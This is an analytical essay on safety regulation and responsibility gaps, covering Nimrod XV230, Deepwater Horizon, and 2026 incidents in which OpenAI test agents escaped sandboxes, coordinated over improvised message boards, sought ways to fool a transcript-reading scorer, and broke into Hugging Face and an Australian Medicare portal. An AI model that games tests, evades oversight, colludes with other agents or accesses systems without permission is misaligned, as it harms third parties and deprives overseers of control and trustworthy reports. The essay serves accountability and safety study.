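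International comparisons favor the North Sea. *The Role of the Regulator* (Weaver, 2014) reports that the offshore fatality rate was more than four times as high in the United States as in Europe between 2004 and 2009. But the countries differed in much more than their use of safety cases. For instance, Britain's good workplace safety record is at least a century older than its offshore regime, as Leveson (2014) pointed out on an engineers' mailing list in *The Next Accident Awaits*.

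### An aircraft that everyone assumed was safe

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems, a defense contractor, had drawn up the aircraft's safety case with a Ministry of Defence project team, while another company, QinetiQ, acted as independent adviser. The government asked the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) examined how these organizations had produced the safety case.

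They had taken nearly four years and spent more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Yet the safety case missed the main danger, a risk of fire from a hot-air duct and the in-flight refueling equipment. In a passage reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave concluded that people working with proper skill and care would have found this risk and prevented the loss.

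Those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was some evidence of safety, but weak evidence about rare failures, and an aging aircraft can develop faults it did not have when new. The assumption also defeated the purpose of the safety case, because people who already believed the aircraft was safe were collecting documents to support that conclusion.

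Haddon-Cave (2017) later told the nuclear industry that military safety cases had created a culture of "paper safety". His complaints included their length, the lack of input from the people who operated the equipment, and audits that checked only whether someone had followed the process. He wanted to keep safety cases but call them "Risk Cases", presumably so that authors would start from what could go wrong. The new name might help a conscientious engineer, but a contractor could still fill in the document mechanically.

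The review process was also much weaker than the one offshore. The ministry operated the aircraft, commissioned the safety case and had the final say on it. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* adds that the ministry accepted BAE's word that the work was complete. A different decision could therefore have prevented the deaths, and the engineers could have known enough to make it, since recognizing the danger of fuel near a hot duct required no new science. But they had no outside regulator like HSE to make them look again.

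### A regulator that collected the oil money

Deepwater Horizon was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, where American law did not require a safety case. On April 20, 2010, the Macondo well blew out. The explosion and fire killed 11 people, and more than four million barrels of oil went into the sea. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean ran the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement meant to seal the well. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, set up by President Obama, concluded that the companies could have prevented the blowout and traced it to a series of mistakes.

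Some of these mistakes involved evidence the companies already had. Halliburton's cement had repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests, but its managers let the job continue, apparently without first getting good results. Later, people on the rig misread a negative-pressure test, in which a crew lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether oil or gas flows in.

The National Academies' *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) describes the American rules of the time as mainly prescriptive. But they did not require the negative-pressure test or set detailed rules for testing the cement, according to a passage of the commission's report republished as *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011). No regulator had to review the result of the pressure test before work continued. The National Academies committee thought such a review could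 have exposed the leak into the well.

The agency responsible, the Minerals Management Service, oversaw safety and also collected the government's income from offshore leases and royalties. The commission said this gave the agency an incentive "from birth" to promote drilling, according to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. Bob Graham, one of the commission's chairs, said revenue had consistently taken priority over safety and that the regulators lacked expertise, as ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions* reported. The agency reviewed applications to drill, but its power to reject them was of little use when its staff could not judge the technology.

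A safety case might not have saved the rig on its own. A few weeks before the blowout, Transocean had commissioned a survey of its crews. On Deepwater Horizon, 46% of those surveyed felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The surveyors warned that frontline crews probably believed they knew all the hazards when they did not. A company in that position could easily write an honest safety case that missed the same hazards, and much would then depend on whether the reviewer noticed.

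The reviewer would not have found a warning in BP's safety figures either. The company had reported a fall of about 75% in injuries and spills since 1999, and its recent offshore record in the Gulf was reportedly excellent. Those figures mostly reflected BP's success at preventing everyday accidents, not its control of well pressure.

The commission recommended that individual facilities follow an approach similar to the North Sea safety case, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. The United States made safety and environmental management systems compulsory after the blowout. Weaver describes these systems as borrowing many North Sea principles, since each company must identify and reduce its major hazards. However, the American rules did not copy the requirement that a regulator accept the company's case before operations begin.

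### Confirmation bias

Leveson, who had advised the commission, opposed bringing safety cases to the United States. Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes and overlook evidence against it. An engineer whose job is to argue that a rig is safe will look for reasons to think so. Reviewers have the same bias, in her view, so a second reader may not help much. She prefers rules based on past accidents. Her reason, given in a later message, is that a company that must follow a fixed procedure cannot choose which information to show the regulator.

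She also doubts that regulators could find enough qualified staff. Norway had about 100 people, all with postgraduate training or the equivalent, to check 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. A European regulator once told her that the systems in his industry had become too complex for officials to understand in detail, so they relied on the companies' probability calculations. She asked how they could tell whether the calculations were reasonable, and he had no answer.

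Wilkinson accepts that confirmation bias is a problem, and says this is why Britain and Australia insist that the regulator challenge each case rigorously. He considers the Nimrod a seriously flawed example of a safety case and thinks Leveson relies on it too much. HSE's records partly support him. For example, its assessors found fundamental flaws in one rig's risk calculations, and the owner did substantial further work and resubmitted parts of its case. But such records can only include errors that reviewers noticed, while Leveson is worried about those that both sides miss.

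Fixed rules can hide errors too. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* argues that a general standard also depends on an argument for why compliance makes a system safe, but nobody has to state that argument for each system, so nobody may notice when the standard does not suit an unusual design. The 737 MAX fits this description rather well. A written safety case would have had to defend the assumption about how quickly pilots would respond to MCAS, though someone would still have had to mention the test pilot's slow reaction.

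Leveson cited civil aviation as proof that prescriptive rules work, but that was several years before the MAX crashes. Ladkin (2014) asked in the same discussion, in *The Next Accident Awaits*, why confirmation bias, if it was such a large problem, did not badly affect the company engineers who check aircraft designs for the FAA. Boeing's representatives later stayed silent about the test pilot, which weakens Ladkin's reply, although pressure from their employer may explain their silence just as well as bias does.

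Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, safety researchers who examined the criticisms of safety cases, take confirmation bias seriously but reject some other criticisms because they rest on false premises, such as the idea that companies write safety cases only once a design is finished. Wilkinson and Leveson also agree that very few rigorous studies compare safety cases with other forms of regulation. Leveson thinks advocates of safety cases should have to supply the evidence, which is fair when a country is considering an expensive change. HSE put the cost of its regulations at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

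### What made the offshore review stronger

| Case | Who checked the safety argument | Power to stop operations | Main hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| British offshore installations from late 1995 | Specialists at HSE, separate from the operator | HSE could refuse to accept the case | Fire, explosion and structural failure |
| Nimrod XV230 | The ministry that operated the aircraft, with an outside adviser | The ministry could ground its own aircraft | Fuel near a hot duct |
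| Deepwater Horizon | Nobody, because the law required no safety case | The regulator could refuse a drilling application | Oil and gas under high pressure |

A regulator needs independence, skill and the power to refuse approval. The Minerals Management Service had some power but lacked the skill, and the Ministry of Defence lacked independence because it was judging its own aircraft. HSE came closest to having all three, though the evidence that this saved lives is mostly forecasts.

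Engineers understood the main hazard in all three cases. They knew how fuel burns and roughly what pressure a well contains, so a competent reviewer could tell whether a safety argument left something out. Thirty years after Piper Alpha, Lord Cullen said in a speech that warning signs had very often come before the major accidents he had read about. A reviewer of a trained AI model could not count on such signs or on comparable calculations.

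A safety case would still have one advantage for AI, which is that a regulator could refuse permission for a training run if the developer could not show it was safe. The developer's ignorance would then count against it, unlike that of a Canadian department filling in its questionnaire. The regulator would have to be willing to refuse repeatedly, perhaps for every advanced model, even when companies had a great deal of money at stake. If it began accepting arguments because they sounded reasonable, it would be in the same position as the European official who could not answer Leveson's question.

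## The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026

In July 2026, without being told to, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not intend to release the model behind most of the attack, so an audit that ends with a launch decision, like the one Raji and colleagues designed, might never have examined that model.

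Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR's three investigators, one of them from the research group Redwood Research, had spent six days at OpenAI.

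### A hacking test with impossible tasks

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI used a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Agents were instructed to use only that flaw and warned that any other method would count as a failure. OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block hacking requests, because refusals would reveal little about the models' abilities.

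OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, a closed computing environment without direct internet access. But the agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them download these from an internal server that many sandboxes shared.

Some of the tasks probably had no solution. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. According to METR, the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit with the specified flaw. An agent given an impossible task could succeed only by cheating, and OpenAI had trained its research model to be highly persistent. Tasks from this unsolved group made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

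### When it started and who noticed

| Date (UTC) | What the agents did | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left each other messages on the package server, then reached the internet through it | An OpenAI team noticed message board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the server and scanned the internal network | OpenAI's responders traced an alert to the hacking test and let it continue |
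| July 4–7 | Overloaded the server | OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again and set up new message boards | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| July 16 | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| July 19–20 | Took over parts of OpenAI's own research systems | OpenAI received an alert, stopped the test and linked it to Hugging Face |
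| July 21 | | OpenAI disclosed its role |

Published start dates differ because the accounts count from different events. OpenAI's agents first reached the public internet after the restart at 00:06 on July 8. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which begins at 02:28 on July 9 with the earliest action the company could recover. At that point the agents were still working through other companies' systems. The intrusion itself began at 04:38 on July 11, when the agents first extracted internal data from Hugging Face's production systems.

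OpenAI took nine days to discover that its own agents were responsible. On July 17, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. While investigating the July 19 alert about activity inside OpenAI, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), Hugging Face had already revoked some of them because of the attack.

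By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had tampered with its public models or datasets.

To analyze the attack, Hugging Face first sent the attackers' commands to commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests, so it switched to an openly available model running on its own computers. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about context, since a filter that receives only the commands cannot distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

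OpenAI also changed its description of the main model. On July 21 it blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and an even more capable "pre-release" model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The August report described the second model as a research prototype, comparable in scale to Sol and not intended for release.

### How the agents worked together

OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents when it resumed testing. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on Sol.

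The main board began when one agent concluded its task was impossible and posted a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task without solving it.

The agents could then have submitted these flags and received full marks, because OpenAI's scoring checked only the flags. But they had read the benchmark's published paper and concluded that a scorer would also read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flags. They spent the following days looking for ways to fool that check. The search led them to Hugging Face, where they expected to find records of other test runs.

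OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find the answers online. METR puts more weight on the search for information about the scorer. It estimates that this was the main motive for about 60% of a sample of 100 agents, while about 30% were mainly looking for task solutions or other agents' records. Most agents in the sample gave both reasons, so the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. METR did not have time to check the classification closely.

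A few agents acted as coordinators and assigned work to others. When the agent that had started the board was running out of computing budget, it passed its notes to another agent that had the same task and much more budget left. The agents also developed conventions for claiming shared work and vetoing one another's plans. Some ran experiments that risked ruining their own chance of passing. For example, several installed scripts that would post information about the scorer to the board after the agents had shut down, when it could no longer help them.

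Many agents wrote that they were exceeding their instructions. One explained its decision to continue: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Another refused to take part in the attack. A third vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering, or manipulating a person to get access. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

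At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects an outside process ended them but doesn't know what it was. They stopped more than a day before Hugging Face shut out the rest, so the attack might have gone further if they had kept running.

### The causes

| Cause | Human decision | Was the risk known beforehand? | Tool that might have caught it |
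|---|---|---|---|
| A shared server gave isolated agents a route to the internet | Connect the sandboxes to it, and reconnect them after July 5 | Yes, agents had used this route in May | Security review |
| Many tasks had no solution | Run them anyway, some with budgets that lasted for days | Partly, since OpenAI already knew that some training tasks were faulty | Documentation of the benchmark's faults |
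| OpenAI did little monitoring of agents' reasoning in research tests | Concentrate such monitoring on internal coding work | Partly, since the same test had already set off a security alert | Live monitoring |
| Training rewarded cheating | Score agents on results they could get by cheating | The general problem was well known, but OpenAI found the increase in this model only afterwards | Model evaluation, or an audit of training records |
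| Tests went on after warnings | Continue on June 27 and restart on July 7 | Yes | Internal audit of incident response |
| Agents cooperated without permission | Run thousands of agents at once on shared equipment | Staff had seen messages between agents by late May, but not an attack on this scale | Model evaluation with many agents together |

The last column is a judgment about what each tool could plausibly have found. Monitoring is the only tool that has been even roughly tested, and OpenAI ran that test itself.

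### A failure inside the company

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. On June 27 the company's responders linked an alert to the hacking test and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On July 5 responders found that agents had full administrator control of the server. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about, stopped giving new runs a shared password, and resumed hacking tests two days later.

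OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that time, or understand what it meant that agents were communicating. Boeing's chief project engineer also did not know about the test pilot's slow reaction.

OpenAI would have done better on July 5 to remove the package server from this research environment entirely before resuming the tests, a step it took only after the attack. Agents would then have lost the route they used three days later. They might have found another, but the tests would at least have resumed without a known weak point.

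Monitoring might have helped too. OpenAI has systems that monitor a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting, and says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for, and a system sensitive enough to catch this attack may also raise many false alarms.

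When OpenAI reran the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the filters that block hacking, but this result suggests that it could have kept other safeguards, such as instructions to stay within bounds. It is less clear how much such instructions would reduce the hacking performance that the test was meant to measure.

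### Cooperation that nobody had requested

OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of an automated group of agents attacking without authorization. Someone who reviewed OpenAI's procedures before May 2026 would probably have checked whether each sandbox was secure. They would have had little reason to ask what a thousand agents might do together, since the agents were not supposed to know about each other. A standard model evaluation that tested one agent at a time would not have revealed the danger either. METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a very long time.

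Repairing the server also didn't change the research model, which OpenAI had trained during the months when agents were using the earlier message board. The rebuild on July 6 erased the old messages, but on July 8 agents found a new way to leave messages. Cleaning a contaminated machine in a food plant removes the hazard, but OpenAI ran the same model on the rebuilt server.

One of METR's investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. That was a personal view, but evidence from training gives the concern some support. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes the models extended this habit to other channels. It also found training tasks that had rewarded cheating. In one, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without access to the original broke into the place where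 the original was stored and copied it. The agent received a reward, which made similar behavior more likely. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed forbidden systems more often, and the more serious kinds of unauthorized communication also became more common.

The tendency therefore had a human cause, although it is hard to name one decision that a reasonable person would have made differently. Nobody at OpenAI chose to reward break-ins. Persistence and teamwork are useful skills, and developers have known for years that models find unintended ways to score well. OpenAI could have checked its training records before it gave this model a hacking test, but a check in June might have missed the pattern. OpenAI found it by reviewing millions of records with its latest methods and the benefit of hindsight.

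The argument that no review had predicted the cooperation is strong for early May but weak for July, because by then staff had seen agents communicating on at least two occasions. Staff didn't need to know why the agents were communicating to decide that tests should wait until someone understood it.

The hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring than it first appears. If it had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained. A single agent found both the first working Hugging Face passwords and the first way into the company's production systems. Seven agents would have had much less help from others, but at this scale even a rare tendency can produce an agent that finds a way in.

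### Breaches at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches by their agents during tests, so OpenAI's package server can't be the whole explanation. Competing developers may make similar mistakes when they isolate their tests, and they may also train their models in similar ways. Either would produce breaches at several companies, so the recurrence doesn't show whether the companies share a weakness in how they run tests or their models share a tendency.

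Checking whether the same behavior appears in different settings is more informative. METR notes that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards, and cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute on unsanctioned behavior during cyber testing. OpenAI says reward hacking occurs in all current frontier language models. OpenAI has an interest in presenting the problem as common to the industry, but METR has less reason to do so.

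OpenAI's own records show the behavior outside hacking tests. On May 8, an agent needed files from the internet to complete a spreadsheet. It could not reach them, so it tried to break through the package server. More than one model behaved this way. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public with more safeguards, took part in the July attack. Sol made up 5% of the agents involved, but this does not show that it was less likely to join, because its share also depends on how many Sol agents OpenAI had launched.

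This evidence supports both explanations. Models from several developers seem to look for forbidden routes when the permitted ones fail, but the developers' choices determine how often this happens and what the agents can reach. A stronger test would be to run different companies' models in identical sandboxes on the same impossible tasks, with and without the safeguards used in public products. If all the models broke out at similar rates without safeguards and almost never with them, better conduct by developers would probably prevent most such incidents. If some still broke out with the safeguards on, developers would need to change how they train those models.

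### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

No one outside OpenAI seems to have had the power to stop its tests before the attack. On July 6, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the server software, about a weakness, but JFrog had no authority over the tests. Inside OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the leadership, and a board committee oversees safety and security. OpenAI does not mention a review by either body before the restart on July 7.

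Most of the outside pressure came afterwards. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive later said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI itself decided to shut down the research model and later to pause some other training.

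METR had unusually good access. OpenAI gave it about 1,300 transcripts, answered its questions, and twice invited the investigators back when they pointed out gaps in the data. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. But OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove confidential material from the report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where its report notes otherwise. It also acknowledges that, while drafting and editing, it considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future. Gujarat's auditors had a cruder conflict of this kind because they depended on factories for repeat business.

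The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis, although Sol had taken part in the attack. METR noticed several errors in Sol's work and says it could not rule out deliberate deception.

The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, its response to the earlier warnings, or how the behavior arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent root-cause investigations that would examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR expects that a full investigation could take weeks or months. For now, the explanation that training taught the agents to cheat and cooperate comes from OpenAI's own review.

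## Who answers for behavior nobody foresaw: an OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

While searching its records after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI discovered that another of its agents had broken into an Australian government website in June 2026 without anyone in Australia noticing. The agent was supposed to be looking up public spending on medicines, and nobody had told it to break into anything.

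### Twelve weeks between the break-in and the email

The website was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, where researchers find aggregate figures from Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, a federal agency, runs it. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model had trouble getting the figures.

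Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on June 19, Australian time, it turned to the Medicare portal and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. The portal is separate from the systems that handle individual claims, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

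OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on September 10, 83 days after the break-in, at a mailbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff found the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email. In it, OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords. That appears to have been wrong, because Anews lists credentials among the things that OpenAI later said the agent had accessed.

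Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on September 24, and OpenAI apologized four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On October 6, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported. He also agreed that the break-in "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent the email.

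### Control and foresight

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this kind of problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). People usually blame someone for an outcome only if that person had enough control over it and could have foreseen it. The maker of an ordinary machine meets both conditions, because the design fixes what the machine will do. If an operator ignores the manual, the blame moves to them.

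Matthias argued that learning machines weaken both conditions. An engineer can read a conventional program and correct a faulty instruction, but nobody can read a neural network this way or foresee everything it will do. A machine that learns by trial and error also has to make some mistakes to learn. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

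The Medicare case fits Matthias's account of foresight better than his account of control. OpenAI probably could not have predicted that a question about skin medicines would end in an attack on a government server. But it chose the agent's safeguards and internet access, and it could have stopped the test at any time if someone had been watching. Matthias was thinking mainly of machines that go on learning after their makers hand them over, whereas OpenAI was still running this agent itself.

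### How people avoid answering for computers

Responsibility for what computers do was hard to assign even before machine learning became common. Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) describes four barriers to accountability, all at least partly visible in the Australian case.

She called the first "many hands". Some people at OpenAI trained the model, and others presumably chose the test questions, configured its network access or decided how closely to monitor it. Services Australia was still running what Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* calls a dated legacy system. Each contribution may look minor or reasonable to the person who made it.

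The second barrier is the habit of treating bugs as inevitable, which makes any particular fault seem to be nobody's responsibility. The industry's term "misalignment" can have the same effect. Dana McKay, a computing scholar at RMIT University, called it "a bit disingenuous" in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, because developers build these models to overcome obstacles.

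People can also blame the AI agent itself. The Australian government described a "rogue AI agent", and OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". Both phrases are accurate enough, but they blame the agent and leave out whoever gave it internet access. But OpenAI later apologized in its own name.

Nissenbaum's last barrier is ownership without liability. She was writing about software companies that claimed full rights to their programs but disclaimed responsibility for the damage the programs caused. OpenAI had no contract with Services Australia, so it had no disclaimer to rely on. It still owns whatever it learned from the test, and is not expected to face legal consequences, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

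Sometimes the wrong person gets the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares human operators to a car's crumple zone, which is designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. An operator who had little control takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. The Arizona test driver who pleaded guilty after the 2018 crash is a plausible example, although she was allegedly watching television.

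The Medicare agent had no human operator, so the people most likely to absorb the blame for its behavior were the Services Australia staff who took 36 hours to open an email, or the OpenAI employees who chose where to send it. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told the committee OpenAI's staff had seen the break-in as a technical matter and contacted their technical counterparts. He called the response "not good enough" but didn't blame them personally. That kept the blame with the company, where it belongs, but it also means the public still doesn't know who made which decisions.

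### Four things that can be missing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the responsibility gap is several problems that need different remedies.

Matthias's problem is what they call a culpability gap, where nobody deserves blame or punishment for a harm. Australian law has an offense of unauthorized access to restricted data, but it requires proof of a state of mind. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer, told Information Age that an agent "cannot hold intent or knowledge at all". A prosecutor would have to prove that the company or a person in it had the intention or knowledge, which Hattie expects to be very difficult when the operator neither directed nor foresaw what the agent did.

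There is a gap in moral accountability when the people involved don't understand a system well enough to explain their actions to those affected. OpenAI could describe the sequence of events in some detail, but it explained the agent's attack on the server by saying little more than that the model had difficulty finding an answer.

Public accountability means that officials must explain themselves to citizens, but in this case the Australian government depended heavily on OpenAI for its facts. Information Age reported that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles at first described the agents' visits to three other government sites as "entirely normal". Days later, OpenAI apologized for unauthorized access to "websites", in the plural. The government has also kept its own review secret, apparently for national security reasons, so citizens can't judge how well its agencies performed.

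The last gap is in active responsibility, the sense among designers and managers that preventing a harm is part of their job. Someone who sets up a research test may think their job is to measure how well a model answers questions, and leave the safety of other people's servers to someone else. An impact assessment could help, since the person filling it in would at least have to ask which websites an agent might harm. Punishing someone afterwards would help less, unless it changed how people understood their jobs.

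### The case that there is no gap

Some philosophers think Matthias was mistaken. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new kinds of technology. People demand explanations, ask for repairs and change how they treat each other, often before they have settled who deserves blame. If one of these responses doesn't suit a case, another usually does. The Australian case offers some support for this view. Parliament questioned OpenAI, the company apologized and changed its procedures, and nobody had to prove that an employee intended the break-in.

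In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that no blame is missing when a machine causes harm. If everyone took proper care, the harm is blameless, like damage from an unforeseeable storm. Otherwise, the careless designer, manager or regulator deserves blame for letting the machine cause harm. They see the real problem as a "control gap", which exists when a machine is riskier than is morally acceptable.

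This argument is hard to fault on blame, but it doesn't settle who should compensate the victim or who should prevent the next accident. It also depends on knowing what proper care would be. AI developers have few well-tested standards, so the people judging them may be unable to tell a blameless accident from a careless one.

The denial is more plausible when an organization is involved. Christian List and Philip Pettit argued in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group with its own procedures for forming judgments and acting on them can be responsible for an outcome even when no member is fully to blame. Each of OpenAI's teams might have acted sensibly while no one at the company checked what its agents did to outside websites.

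In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose that courts hold the people and companies that build and use AI agents to objective standards of care, rather than look for a machine's intentions. Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) compares using an AI agent to employing a human one. Employers rely on incentives, monitoring and the threat of punishment, and Kolt doubts that these will work well on software that acts very fast and makes decisions nobody can interpret. A human researcher who couldn't find the spending figures would have risked their job by hacking the portal. The threat of punishment still works on the company, as long as someone can find out what its agents have done.

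### What exactly was unforeseeable?

Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the break-in depends on how specifically one describes it. Nobody would have predicted that an agent would attack the Medicare statistics server at dawn on June 19, but by then it was reasonable to predict that an agent that couldn't get the data it needed might try a forbidden route. OpenAI staff had noticed agents in another test reaching the internet without permission in May.

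Courts have long dealt with this problem. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen had left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it, and a boy was burned when a lamp fell in and caused an explosion. Britain's highest court held the employer liable because burns from a lamp were a foreseeable kind of injury, even though the explosion was unexpected. A court applying the same reasoning to the Medicare break-in would ask whether intrusions by blocked agents were foreseeable in general.

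OpenAI also had realistic alternatives. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that preventing such attacks could be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. That would have defeated the purpose of testing online research, but OpenAI could have supplied saved copies of public web pages or watched the agents as they worked. According to Information Age's report on the hearing, Kwon called the attack "not super-sophisticated".

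A different decision about internet access would probably have prevented the break-in, and it is fairly clear that OpenAI could have known enough to make it. The case is therefore weaker evidence for a responsibility gap than the word "rogue" suggests. The theory matters more for a future case in which no earlier incident had warned the developer.

### Who pays when the estimate was wrong

Blame is about whether someone deserves criticism or punishment, and liability is about who has to pay. A company can be liable for harm without being to blame for it. Suppose a developer could spend $1 million on a precaution that would certainly prevent an accident costing other people $100 million. The developer sincerely believes the chance of the accident is 0.1%, but it is really 5%.

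Under a negligence rule, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American judges sometimes explain this with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. On the developer's estimate, the expected harm is 0.001 × $100 million, or $100,000, so spending $1 million to avoid it looks wasteful. But the true expected harm is $5 million, five times the price of the precaution. If a court accepts that the estimate was reasonable at the time, the developer owes nothing and the victims bear the loss.

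Under strict liability, the developer pays the $100 million whatever it believed. A developer that expects to lose $100,000 still won't spend $1 million on the precaution, but strict liability gives it a reason to check its estimate.

To see this, suppose the 0.1% comes from being 98% confident that there is no danger at all and suspecting, with a probability of 2%, that the chance of an accident is 5%. A study would show which is true, and the developer would buy the precaution if the danger turned out to be real. From the developer's point of view, the expected costs are:

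| Choice | Negligence, if the court considers only what the developer believed | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Don't investigate | $0 | $100,000 |
| Investigate, and take the precaution if needed | $20,000 plus the study | $20,000 plus the study |

The $20,000 is the expected cost of a 2% chance of having to spend $1 million. Under strict liability, any study that costs less than $80,000 pays for itself. Under this version of negligence, even a free study loses money, because the company is fully excused if it doesn't know about a problem but must act if it does. Such a company would therefore have a financial reason to avoid internal audits.

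Real negligence law is usually less forgiving, since a court can ask what the developer should have known. If the study would have cost $50,000, skipping it was itself careless, and the two rules lead to much the same result. The law and economics scholar Steven Shavell analyzed this in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (1992). Negligence gives a good incentive to investigate only if courts also judge whether the company investigated enough. For a trained AI model, a court would have to decide which tests a careful developer would have run, and experts may well disagree about that.

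Neither rule helps much with a danger nobody has thought of. A developer without even the 2% suspicion sees no reason to pay for the study.

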